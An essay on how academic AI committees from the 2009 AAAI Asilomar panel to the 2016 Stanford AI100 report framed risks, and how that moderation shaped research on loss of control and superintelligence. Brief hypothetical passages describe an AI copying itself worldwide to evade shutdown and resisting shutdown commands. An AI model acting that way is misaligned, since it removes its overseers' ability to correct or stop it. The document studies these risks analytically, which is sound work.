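# Moderation in academic AI committees and its effect on which AI risks were studied, 2009 to 2026

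## What moderation means in an expert committee

Since 2009, scientific societies, universities and governments have asked committees of AI researchers how worried people should be about artificial intelligence. Part of the answer concerns near-term risks, meaning harms from systems already in use or soon to be, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy, fraud and lost jobs. The harder part concerns catastrophic scenarios, in which AI could cause very large and possibly irreversible harm. Some of these scenarios end in human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and the chance of this is called existential risk.

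Moderation means presenting a committee's position as a balanced one between two extremes. Most of these committees have done this, typically by placing themselves between people who foresee disaster and people who foresee a golden age. The members may sincerely hold the middle view. They may also have chosen a middle tone for the sake of their readers or their field.

### Loss of control, intelligence explosion, superintelligence

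Loss of control means AI systems act outside human direction and people have no clear way to regain control. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers around the world before its operators switch it off, so that nobody can find and delete every copy.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares official definitions of loss of control, which differ in how severe a case must be to qualify. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes any case in which people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that governments commissioned in 2023, includes only cases with no clear path to regaining control. A committee that adopts the European definition will judge the risk more likely because more events qualify. *The 2026 Singapore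 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, covers both cases where AI systems actively undermine the controls on them and cases where people passively cede control.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that begins when AI systems improve AI systems. If one system takes twelve months to build a successor twice as capable, the successor takes six, the next takes three, and so on, then the endless series of doublings fits within two years. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beats every human at intellectual work could design still better machines.

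The example describes hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, a quantity x rises at a rate kx, and each doubling takes the same time. If it rises at a rate kx² instead, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at time 1/(kx₀), where x₀ is the starting value. No physical quantity can grow to infinity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S, though nobody knows where the bend would come. Their reason is that training runs, experiments and new hardware take time and money even if machines do all the research.

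Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A single system that outdid the best doctors at diagnosis, the best lawyers at argument and the best physicists at physics would be on its way to qualifying, but a program that only beats everyone at the board game Go would not. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, only matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Mustafa Suleyman (2025) makes the same distinction in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly, as a system that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

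An intelligence explosion, superintelligence and loss of human control are separate ideas, though people often confuse them and committees have sometimes dismissed them together. Humans could lose control of a system that is far from superintelligent, and superintelligence could arrive slowly, without an explosion. A good argument against an explosion therefore doesn't refute most of the case about control.

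### From a charge to a risk agenda

An expert committee starts with a charge, the question a sponsor wants answered. The sponsor or a chair picks the members, who argue and draft a report. The report goes to readers who usually have more power than the members but less technical knowledge.

The International AI Safety Report is an unusually well-documented case. World leaders mandated it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was produced. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than thirty writers had full discretion over the content. Outside specialists read early drafts. A later draft went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of members nominated by over thirty countries and international organisations. The report is intended for policymakers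 but makes no specific policy recommendations.

Committees like this one seldom have money or legal authority. They exert influence by changing the risk agenda, the list of AI risks that a body says deserve research, money or policy. They can do this in several ways.

Naming a risk is the most visible thing an expert committee does. An expert report on frontier AI policy in California mentioned loss of control in 2025, and the state's Senate Bill 53 then included it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced systems must identify, respond to and report. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) presents the statute as reflecting the earlier report. That is plausible, but legislators could also have found the risk in the European code, which named it too.

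Funding tends to go to the risks that have been named, though unevenly. Public institutes have to divide limited staff and budgets among many dangers. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the Korea AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses mainly on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

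Repetition matters because one committee can lead to another. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, the main scientific society of AI researchers), Eric Horvitz commissioned its 2008–2009 panel. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, he traces Stanford's hundred-year study of AI back to that panel. When people and framing pass from one committee to the next, a later report that agrees with an earlier one is weaker confirmation than it looks.

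Committees can also omit risks of any kind, and an omission is much harder to interpret when they don't explain it. For their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had addressed. They explained that they did this to complement other assessments, including a United Nations panel with a broader remit.

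### Four forms of moderation

Committees have moderated in four recurring ways, and the differences between them matter more than the shared tone.

*Pairing the extremes* means setting aside utopia and catastrophe together. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, did this by grouping both as "radical perspectives". Many predictions of utopia and catastrophe assume that machines will become enormously capable, so a good argument against that assumption counts against both. But if the committee's only reason is that both outcomes are extreme, the pairing proves nothing, because even if a machine-made utopia is implausible, that is not evidence that machines will stay under control.

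*Turning to the near term* means answering a question about distant dangers by pointing to present ones. The usual justification is that researchers can do something about biased lending software today but little about a machine that does not yet exist. This is a reasonable way to rank tasks if the distant danger really is distant and preparation can wait. Both conditions are empirical, but committees that turn to the near term often don't examine them.

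*Technical restatement* means describing a feared outcome as an ordinary research problem. "Machines might take over" becomes "how reliably does this system accept a shutdown command?" The table of contents of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists loss-of-control risk assessment alongside system evaluations and secure testing infrastructure. The proposed method is to track precursor capabilities, the abilities a system would need before it could escape control, such as copying itself without help or resisting shutdown. This approach can lead researchers to neglect risks that are harder to measure. A laboratory test of shutdown resistance reveals little about a society that gradually hands its decisions to software, and it does not provide an estimate of the chance of extinction.

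*Open disagreement* means reporting that experts differ without saying who is right. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They endorse neither view and describe a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. This restraint also leaves readers unable to tell an even split from a large majority facing a few dissenters.

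A committee can keep a catastrophic scenario on the risk agenda by restating it as a technical problem that a laboratory can take on and a funder can pay for, or by disagreeing openly about it, which leaves a question the next committee has to revisit. Pairing the scenario with the opposite extreme or turning to the near term tends to remove it from the agenda, because neither leaves anyone with anything to do about it.

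A committee can give a scenario a low estimate and still keep the subject open. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but recommends continued monitoring and research, partly because better measurement guards against overreaction as well as inaction. A committee's recommendations affect whether a scenario is studied further more than its estimate does. Real reports also mix forms of moderation, sometimes within a page.

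### Boundary work

The sociology of science offers one explanation for why scientists would want to distance themselves from dramatic predictions. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how scientists separate their field from what they regard as non-science, by selecting flattering characteristics of science and contrasting them with a rival. Thomas Gieryn called this boundary work and found that it occurs when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, expel rivals from within, or protect its autonomy from outside control.

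Scientists draw the boundary of science differently depending on whom they are distinguishing themselves from. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science, described science as empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, and as theoretical and pure when contrasting it with engineering. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists excluded the phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull. George Combe, phrenology's leading advocate, failed to get a university chair or a phrenological section in the British Association.

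Gieryn's third case is an expert committee, a 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences that considered whether open scientific communication was helping the Soviet military. Its members came from organised science, industry and government. They distinguished basic university research from its technological uses and concluded that the research should stay free of restrictions. Elsewhere in the report they blurred this distinction, stressing how much American technology owed to basic research and hinting that such research deserved more federal money.

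AI researchers have found it convenient to contrast themselves with science fiction and with futurists who write about machine minds for a general public. That contrast persists in AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* criticizes how often people in the field treat loss of control as speculation close to science fiction. A signatory of an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence argued in Asia Times that the boundary with science fiction has shifted, because leading companies now pursue as an engineering goal what was once fiction.

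Someone who says "serious scientists do not believe this" may be defending the profession as well as describing the evidence. The concept of boundary work helps readers notice this, but identifying boundary work does not show that the excluded claim was right. The anatomists had professional reasons to keep phrenology out, and phrenology was also wrong.

### The fallacy of the middle

A committee that has identified two extremes can easily start to assume that the truth probably lies between them. This fallacy is often called the argument to moderation. If one engineer rates a bridge at ten tonnes and another at forty, its capacity still depends on the steel, not on the average of their ratings. The middle also depends on who defines the extremes, so a sufficiently extreme prediction on one side can shift the "balanced" position toward it without adding any evidence.

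Finding the middle of a range of probabilities requires choosing a kind of average. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 5. The ordinary average is about 1 in 10, while the geometric mean, which treats ratios evenly, is about 1 in 70. If the catastrophe is human extinction, neither figure supports a moderate level of concern. Reports that speak of a "balanced view" often confuse a middling probability with a middling response. In a related point about forecasting, Genewein and colleagues argue that where growth compounds, small uncertainties widen so fast that the mean or median prediction may be of little use to someone who has to decide.

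A middle position can be correct, but for reasons other than its being in the middle. The evidence may support it directly. Averaging several estimates also works when they come from comparably reliable people whose errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel. It works badly when everyone has relied on the same sources. A compromise over action can be sensible even when a compromise over fact is not. Policymakers who face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma may lock in useless rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait, so funding research and monitoring in the meantime is a defensible middle course.

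### Belief or strategy

The main difficulty in judging these committees is telling whether those that called a risk unlikely believed it or said it for tactical reasons. Members may have seen the AI programs of their day fail at simple tasks and concluded in good faith that talk of superintelligence was premature. A committee worried about funding or public panic could have published the same words.

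Gieryn wrote that no one could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the 1982 panel of "bad faith". Science is both pure and applied, so each description was true, and professional interest influenced only which one the scientists chose to present. Something similar probably holds for much AI moderation. Horvitz and Selman recorded scepticism about radical outcomes and, in the same document, a suggestion that scientists tell people how unlikely those outcomes were, but planning how to communicate a belief is compatible with holding it.

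Motives are even harder to establish for a committee, because its members may think differently. Bengio and colleagues warn that their text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual contributor. After several rounds of review, a sentence may be one that every member can tolerate but none would have written alone. Researchers can sometimes use minutes, early drafts, dissents and members' later recollections to distinguish what members believed from how they chose to present it. Without such evidence, motive should stay an open question, as it should for climate scientists accused of excessive caution. The effect on which risks get studied is easier to assess, because the same research can go undone whether members sincerely misjudged a risk or kept quiet about it for tactical reasons.

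The committees can be compared on four points. The first is what each committee said about catastrophe, including its exact wording and hedges. The second is whether it based that view on evidence about AI systems, on an argument about what machines can do, or only on the view's distance from two extremes. The third is what research it asked for, and whether any of that work would have helped if the catastrophic scenario turned out to be real. The fourth is who used its words afterwards, which needs separate treatment because committees do not control their readers. If a member writes that an outcome is unlikely "on present evidence", a minister or journalist may quote the sentence without that qualification.

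## 2008 to 2013: the AAAI panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then the president of AAAI, asked some of the field's best-known scientists to study where AI might lead in the long run. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The panel was at least partly a reply to people outside the field. In John Markoff's New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said he had felt that AI researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement, because technology enthusiasts were growing louder and some people were very worried about intelligent machines. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and he likened their ideas to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven.

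### The charge and the members

Horvitz and Selman's panel had a broad charge. Members were to consider when AI might match or surpass human abilities and how that could disrupt society. They were also to review and respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines, and to consider guidelines for research and policies to constrain autonomous systems. The charge referred to I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. After the association posted the charge on its website, a blogger who had found Markoff's account of the meeting rather dull wrote in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) that the official mission was more ambitious than the article had suggested.

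The panel had twenty-five members, including the chairs. Nearly all were AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Manuela Veloso. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, was one of the few from a neighbouring discipline. Nine members later served on the two committees behind *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI.

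Horvitz and Selman split the members into three groups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago led the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. Milind Tambe led one on potentially disruptive advances, and David Waltz led one on ethics and law. They worked by phone and email from mid-2008, and nineteen members then met at the Asilomar conference grounds on the California coast on 21 and 22 February 2009. (Markoff dated the meeting to 25 February and AI100 gives it three days, but the association's own page has the earlier dates, which fell on a weekend. Campbell (2009), in *Smart machines*, an article for New Scientist, also describes a weekend meeting.)

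No one on the panel was known for warning about AI. Wallach and Allen (2009), who had just published a book on machine ethics, noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that no one from the machine ethics community had attended. People who worried about the long term had their own events that year. AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* lists a workshop with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and a debate between Hugo de Garis and J. Storrs Hall titled "Artilect War or Utopia?" At *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute spoke on shaping the intelligence explosion, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute spoke on emulating brains in software. None of these people sat on the AAAI panel, nor did Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky or Stuart Russell, whose arguments about AI risk later reached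 a wide audience.

McAllester, who led the group that assessed the intelligence explosion, took the idea seriously. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow talked to him that summer and recorded his views in *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected computers that people can easily converse with, and then an "AI chain reaction", his name for an intelligence explosion. He later told a correspondent that many panelists had supported the wording of the report, that he personally would not dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades, and that he was trying his hardest to make one happen. He was enthusiastic about the prospect, and the panel included no one known for arguing that an explosion would go badly.

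### The interim report

Horvitz and Selman published a short interim report in August 2009. They begin its section on control with the panel's view that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the ordinary opportunities and difficulties of using AI. They cite Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, for the utopian outcome, but attribute the fear of catastrophe only to "some people" whose concern popular novels and films have fed. Panelists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and Good had made his argument in a scholarly volume, but a reader who knew only the interim report would conclude that the fear of losing control came mostly from fiction.

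Horvitz and Selman write that forecasts of utopia and catastrophe both frighten people because both involve radical change, often through a loss of control over the machines. Their point concerns the public's reaction and gives no reason to doubt either forecast.

In the two sentences that give its verdict, the panel was "overall skeptical" of the radical views, and there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. Horvitz and Selman attach no probability or date to this, do not say how many members agreed, and give no argument for it.

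Members had said more in public a few weeks earlier. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announces a one-hour session on 15 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena, with the two chairs and six other panelists. According to Campbell, they told the audience that the panel unanimously agreed human-level AI is possible in principle. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would occur in the foreseeable future, because they thought no existing project could lead to a self-improving system. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University added that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", systems that do one narrow thing well.

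This was a reasonable argument in 2009, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Horvitz and Selman published. It applies only to the foreseeable future, and it no longer holds once someone starts the kind of project that was missing. It also barely addresses the separate question of control. And if some of the panel's experts thought human-level AI might be 20 years away, preparing for it was not obviously premature. The interim report omits the unanimous agreement, the range of dates and the limit to the foreseeable future.

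The word "overall" also covered a wide range of views. The Pasadena session listed the leaders of the other two groups as speakers but not McAllester, though he may just have been unavailable. In 2015, panel member Barbara Grosz summarised the findings in slides titled *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, and included differences of opinion within the field about loss of control and dystopian and utopian futures. Horvitz said in a later interview that there had been a mix of views and that his own feelings were mixed.

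Most of the sceptics probably meant what they said. Mitchell told Markoff that he had arrived thinking the predictions of Kurzweil and Bill Joy, the Sun Microsystems co-founder who had warned about the dangers of intelligent machines, were far off. Nothing suggests that members privately feared a catastrophe and hid it. The choice about presentation was to publish the majority's impression without its reasons, time limit or dissenters.

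### Reassurance and research

The control group wanted scientists to tell people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to explain why researchers felt comfortable. It also wanted them to educate the public about AI's promise and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Critics quoted this part of the report most.

In the same section, panelists also shared a sense that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means establishing, ideally by mathematical proof, that it stays within a permitted range of behaviour whatever happens to it. Testing a lift on a thousand journeys can show that the doors stayed shut between floors on those journeys, whereas a proof covers every journey the controller could make, provided the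 engineer has described the lift correctly. The panel also reviewed efforts to write formal rules for autonomous machines, which Horvitz and Selman compare to the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. This work would have been useful even if the catastrophic scenario had turned out to be real, because people are less likely to lose control of a system whose limits they can prove.

Some panelists asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a clearer account of the forms it could take. The request was sensible, because exponential and hyperbolic growth would leave people very different amounts of time to react. Horvitz and Selman expected such technical work to clarify how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

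That expectation is hard to reconcile with the advice on outreach. The control group proposed announcing that the likelihood was low before anyone had researched it, and while some of its members thought the outcome still needed to be defined.

### The shorter-term risks

Tambe's group looked at ways AI might soon cause trouble, most strikingly through malware. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI for such attacks, but they could imagine software that studies a person or an organisation for a long time and then secretly harms them. The speakers in Pasadena gave the example of a smartphone virus that monitors its owner's texts, voice, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little help from the thieves who planted it. Mitchell thought researchers could build such a virus, and said of organised crime, "If we could do it, they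 could."

The panel therefore recommended research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before there was any evidence of such crimes. For an intelligence explosion, however, it took the absence of any relevant project as reassuring. The panelists had a fair reason for treating the two differently, since they could describe how to build the malware but not how to build a self-improving machine. Still, in the malware case they did not regard a lack of past examples as a reason to wait.

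The group called for greater effort on AI methods that protect personal information while still letting companies tailor their services. Mitchell said the meeting had made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of data that others collect about people's lives.

The group also worried about the moment when a machine hands control to a person or takes it back. It asked for systems that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, so that the person taking over understands the situation. Horvitz's founding memo for the Stanford study, *Reflections and Framing* (2014), cites China Airlines flight 006 as an example of this danger in ordinary automation. In 1985 an engine on that Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it had almost reached its limits. When the captain switched it off, the aircraft rolled over and fell some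 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

Waltz's group discussed law and ethics, including who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw. It also considered the consequences of letting machines choose medical treatments or targets for weapons, or advise the people who do. Another topic was machines that show feelings they do not have. Horvitz had built one himself, a voice system that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz that this was a great idea, adding, "I have no time for that." The group wanted more research on how people respond to such systems, with help from psychologists, ethicists and legal scholars.

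The interim report does not discuss employment, although the panel's charge had mentioned socioeconomic issues and Markoff reported that the scientists saw a legitimate concern about machines destroying a widening range of jobs.

Several of the panel's shorter-term topics are small versions of the control problem. For example, a pilot who cannot tell what the autopilot has been doing has partly lost control of the aircraft, and research that helps the pilot may also help people who supervise more capable machines. The panel therefore moved away from loss of control less than its language suggests.

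### The comparison with 1975

Asilomar was already famous among scientists for a 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists had halted some experiments because they feared biological hazards. More than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers attended the meeting, which led to guidelines that let the work continue.

Horvitz and Selman write that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also because of the biologists' 1975 meeting there. They wanted AI researchers to show the same sense of social responsibility, and they hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report. But "the symbolism stops there", they write. The biologists had faced fast and recent developments in the middle of a moratorium, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing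 progress", at a pace that AI researchers called somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and cited Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled a general feeling that the field needed careful study but no urgent action.

The contrast was largely fair, because biologists in 1975 could point to the experiments that worried them, while nobody in 2009 could point to an AI experiment that might end in a loss of control. But the argument holds only as long as progress stays slow. Campbell drew an opposing contrast, noting that genetic engineering had no practical applications yet in 1975, whereas by 2009 AI was already choosing routes for drivers and helping lifeguards spot drowning swimmers. Horvitz and Selman acknowledged some of this themselves, writing that reliance on automation was growing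 and that ready-made toolkits were giving developers outside the research community access to advanced methods.

Unlike the 1975 meeting, the 2009 meeting produced no rules. Horvitz told Markoff that some AI research might take place in a high-security laboratory, which resembles the biologists' approach of containing risky experiments. The interim report contains neither this proposal nor any research guidelines, although considering guidelines was part of the panel's charge.

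Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who organised the 1975 meeting, told Markoff that scientists should engage the public before alarm and opposition harden, as he thought had happened with genetically modified food. His advice was about trust, and it applies equally well whether a field's risk is large or small.

### The missing final report

The panel almost certainly never published a final report. Markoff had told readers to expect a report later in 2009. Horvitz and Selman called their August document interim and noted that the final report had not yet come out, and a 2012 reprint still included that note. In 2016 AI100 described what the meeting produced as a "short written report". The association's page on the panel, still online in 2026, links to the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena, but to nothing longer.

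The lack of a later report mattered most for the long-term questions. An interim report can reasonably state a conclusion and leave the reasons for later, but no later report followed, and the short version became the profession's statement on the subject.

### Reception

The panel wanted to calm the public, but the public first heard of it through Markoff's front-page article in the New York Times in July 2009, before the interim report was out. Under an alarming headline about scientists worrying that machines might outsmart people, Markoff reported that they had generally discounted the idea of a highly centralised superintelligence. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, thought the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

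The strongest complaint, that the panel had not explained its position, came from readers who already worried about AI. On an online forum where many of them gathered, one wrote that they had not yet found anything from the panel that justified its position. Another wrote to McAllester to ask whether the panel had made any progress in "sharing the rationale", and received the reply about the chain reaction. The complaint was justified, since the only published reasons were the few that members gave in Pasadena and to reporters.

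Someone on the same forum made the same criticism of the advocates of AI risk, saying they had not set out their own case concisely in standard journals or asked the panelists for their reasons. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect senior AI researchers to pay attention to him without a huge effort on his part, and probably not even then.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to the panel's reassurance for a different reason. *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the technology writer Jaron Lanier as people who were soothing the public too soon, although the panel had treated Kurzweil as one of the extremes. Hibbard accepted that humans might well keep control of their machines, but he feared what some would do with that control, including building robot armies that could keep a dictator in power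 and creating a society in which the rich could buy better minds.

In the 2012 reprint, part of an academic collection on the singularity, two short commentaries follow the report. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher at the University of Tennessee, read the report as expressing the field's disappointment at not having achieved a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, pointed to deep learning as a promising result of work on the brain, and warned that dismissing the radical scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, whose writings had helped prompt the study, was much milder in his commentary. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important, and expected more and more people to take up the larger questions, mostly for happy reasons.

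Some later readers remembered only the panel's scepticism. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, uses the panel as an example of "AI Risk Deniers", people who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. The panel does not fit that description, because it warned about malware, privacy and liability. Yampolskiy's quotation ends at the sentence on loss of control. In the next sentence, which begins with "Nevertheless", the panel asked for research on verification.

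By 2013 the two groups had begun to meet. At that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Stuart Russell chaired a 90-minute panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" The speakers included Thrun, who had been at Asilomar, and Sandberg, who had spoken at the 2009 Singularity Summit. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Bryson (2013), who also spoke, remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial".

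## 2014 to 2016: the first Stanford hundred-year study and its critics

Horvitz thought a single meeting could not address much of what the 2009 panel had raised. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, his 2014 memo framing a successor to the panel, he proposed a programme that would study the effects of AI repeatedly over a century and build an archive. He wanted a university to host it because he expected one to last. He took the idea to colleagues at Stanford early that year, and the university accepted in June.

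AI100 has a standing committee with rotating members. Every five years the committee recruits a study panel to write a report, and it decides what the panel will look at by writing the panel's charge. Barbara Grosz chaired the first standing committee, and Horvitz and Tom Mitchell sat on it. All three had been on the 2009 panel.

### Loss of control in the 2014 memo

Loss of control was one of eighteen topics Horvitz listed for the study. The 2009 interim report had traced the fear mostly to novels and films, but Horvitz now wrote that scientists had raised the possibility too. He distinguished a slow, insidious path to a dangerous superintelligence from a fast one. He asked whether such outcomes are possible, how they could come about, how people could make them less likely in advance, and what research would help. Under a separate topic, safety and autonomy, he called for ways to specify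 and verify safe behaviour, and for systems that recognise when they know too little to act and ask a person for help. He wrote that progress on these would be relevant to loss of control.

This was a more open invitation to study the problem than anything the 2009 panel had published. But Horvitz then described reassurance as part of the work's purpose. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and studies could reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by guiding efforts to make those outcomes less likely. He did not mention that a study might find the danger real and the remedies inadequate, in which case people ought to become more anxious.

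Two other topics in the memo deal more with people's fears about AI than with its dangers. Under psychology, Horvitz asked what lies behind fears of superintelligence and how popular media contribute to them. Under outreach, he asked how anxiety about loss of control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down valuable AI research. He did not ask directly what might happen if people worried too little, though his broader question about the risks of poor understanding could cover that.

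Early in the memo he had also compared the risks of AI with the harm from not using it. Proven AI methods were going unused in hospitals, and he believed that patients were dying as a result. Such delays and missed opportunities, he wrote, "will likely continue to outweigh concerns that some have voiced". That is plausible for most of the concerns on his list, but much harder to establish for extinction, because the loss would be so large that even a tiny probability matters. About seven billion people were alive in 2014, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction would mean 700,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Whether missed benefits outweigh that depends on the actual probability, and Horvitz was proposing the study partly to find out whether the outcome was possible at all.

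### A North American city in 2030

The standing committee wrote its first charge in the summer of 2015, months after an open letter had urged researchers to work on keeping AI safe and beneficial. It considered a survey of AI's subfields and a study of one technology before choosing the theme of life in 2030. It then narrowed the theme to a typical North American city, because cities around the world vary so much and a first panel could cover only a limited amount.

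Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the seventeen-member study panel. Most members were AI researchers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The others included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo. Stone, Etzioni and Milind Tambe had all served on the 2009 panel. In the acknowledgments, the panel thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", but did not say what they had disagreed about.

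AI100 published the panel's report in September 2016. It covers eight domains: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. For each domain, the panel reviewed the past fifteen years and looked ahead to the next fifteen. The panel expected self-driving vehicles to become commonplace soon. It also expected predictive policing to spread, and saw a danger that the police would monitor innocent people.

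The standing committee explained that it left out military uses of AI because the study focused on city life, and said that it did not mean to play down their importance. Loss of control, which had been on Horvitz's list alongside warfare, largely dropped out as well, but the committee did not mention that omission. The study's charge may explain it, since the study covered daily life over fifteen years and most of its members thought loss of control was further off.

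The 52-page report contains very little about catastrophic scenarios. No heading in the table of contents refers to them, and the summary, overview and policy chapter contain about half a dozen sentences on them, most of which set the subject aside.

The panel was more willing to speculate about work. It thought AI was highly unlikely to replace all human jobs within a generation, but that in the long run most citizens might be unable to earn a socially acceptable living from their labour, and a small group at the top might collect most of the gains. It mentioned a guaranteed basic income as one possible response, and wrote that it was "not too soon" for a public debate about sharing the proceeds. Like loss of control, this upheaval was distant, uncertain and not yet observed. The panel thought people should start discussing it anyway, but did not apply the same reasoning to loss of control.

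The panel made three recommendations. It wanted governments to acquire technical expertise in AI, more public and private money to study AI's effects on society, and fewer obstacles to research on fairness, security, privacy and social impact. Some of those obstacles were legal. American laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act left it unclear whether outsiders could take apart a company's AI system to see how it behaved. Permission to do that, and officials able to understand the results, would be useful for examining both biased lending programs and far more dangerous systems. None of the recommendations specifically addressed keeping control of more capable machines.

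The panel also warned against too much fear. It wrote that if society approached AI mainly with suspicion, the resulting missteps would slow the technology or drive it underground, which would hold back work on making it safe. It worried that "scare-mongering" could feed opposition, and its members agreed that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI is not one thing and its risks differ by use. The panel had some evidence for preferring flexible regulation: a study of privacy law had found that strict, detailed rules in France and Spain encouraged companies to do no more than comply, while looser goals with firm enforcement in Germany and the United States worked better. But that evidence concerns the style of regulation and does not show that fear of AI would make AI less safe.

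### What "imminent" rules out

In the report's best-remembered sentence, from the executive summary, the panel contrasted its view with "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

Taken literally, this sentence rules out only a threat to humanity in the near future, which in a report about 2030 presumably means within about fifteen years. It is consistent with a threat in 2045, and it leaves open how likely a later threat is and whether preparations for one should begin now. Astronomers would have good cause for concern about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in forty years, even though it is not an imminent threat. A hurried reader could easily miss this limit, because "no cause for concern" comes first and only the word "imminent" qualifies it.

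The panel's reason was that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and nobody was likely to in the near future. Elsewhere it wrote that near-term systems were unlikely to choose by themselves to harm people. Both statements were reasonable in 2016, when each AI system did one narrow task and every new application took years of specialised work. They addressed the fear that a machine would develop a will of its own. But people who worried about AI professionally were mostly worried that a very capable machine would pursue the goal people gave it when that goal was not quite what they wanted, which could happen even if the machine had no intentions beyond those its designers supplied.

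The panel went further in the overview. "Unlike in the movies," it wrote, there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". "On the horizon" is again a claim about timing, but "probably even possible" is about what machines can ever do. The panel's remarks on narrow, specialised systems do not support that second claim, because they describe only the AI of 2016.

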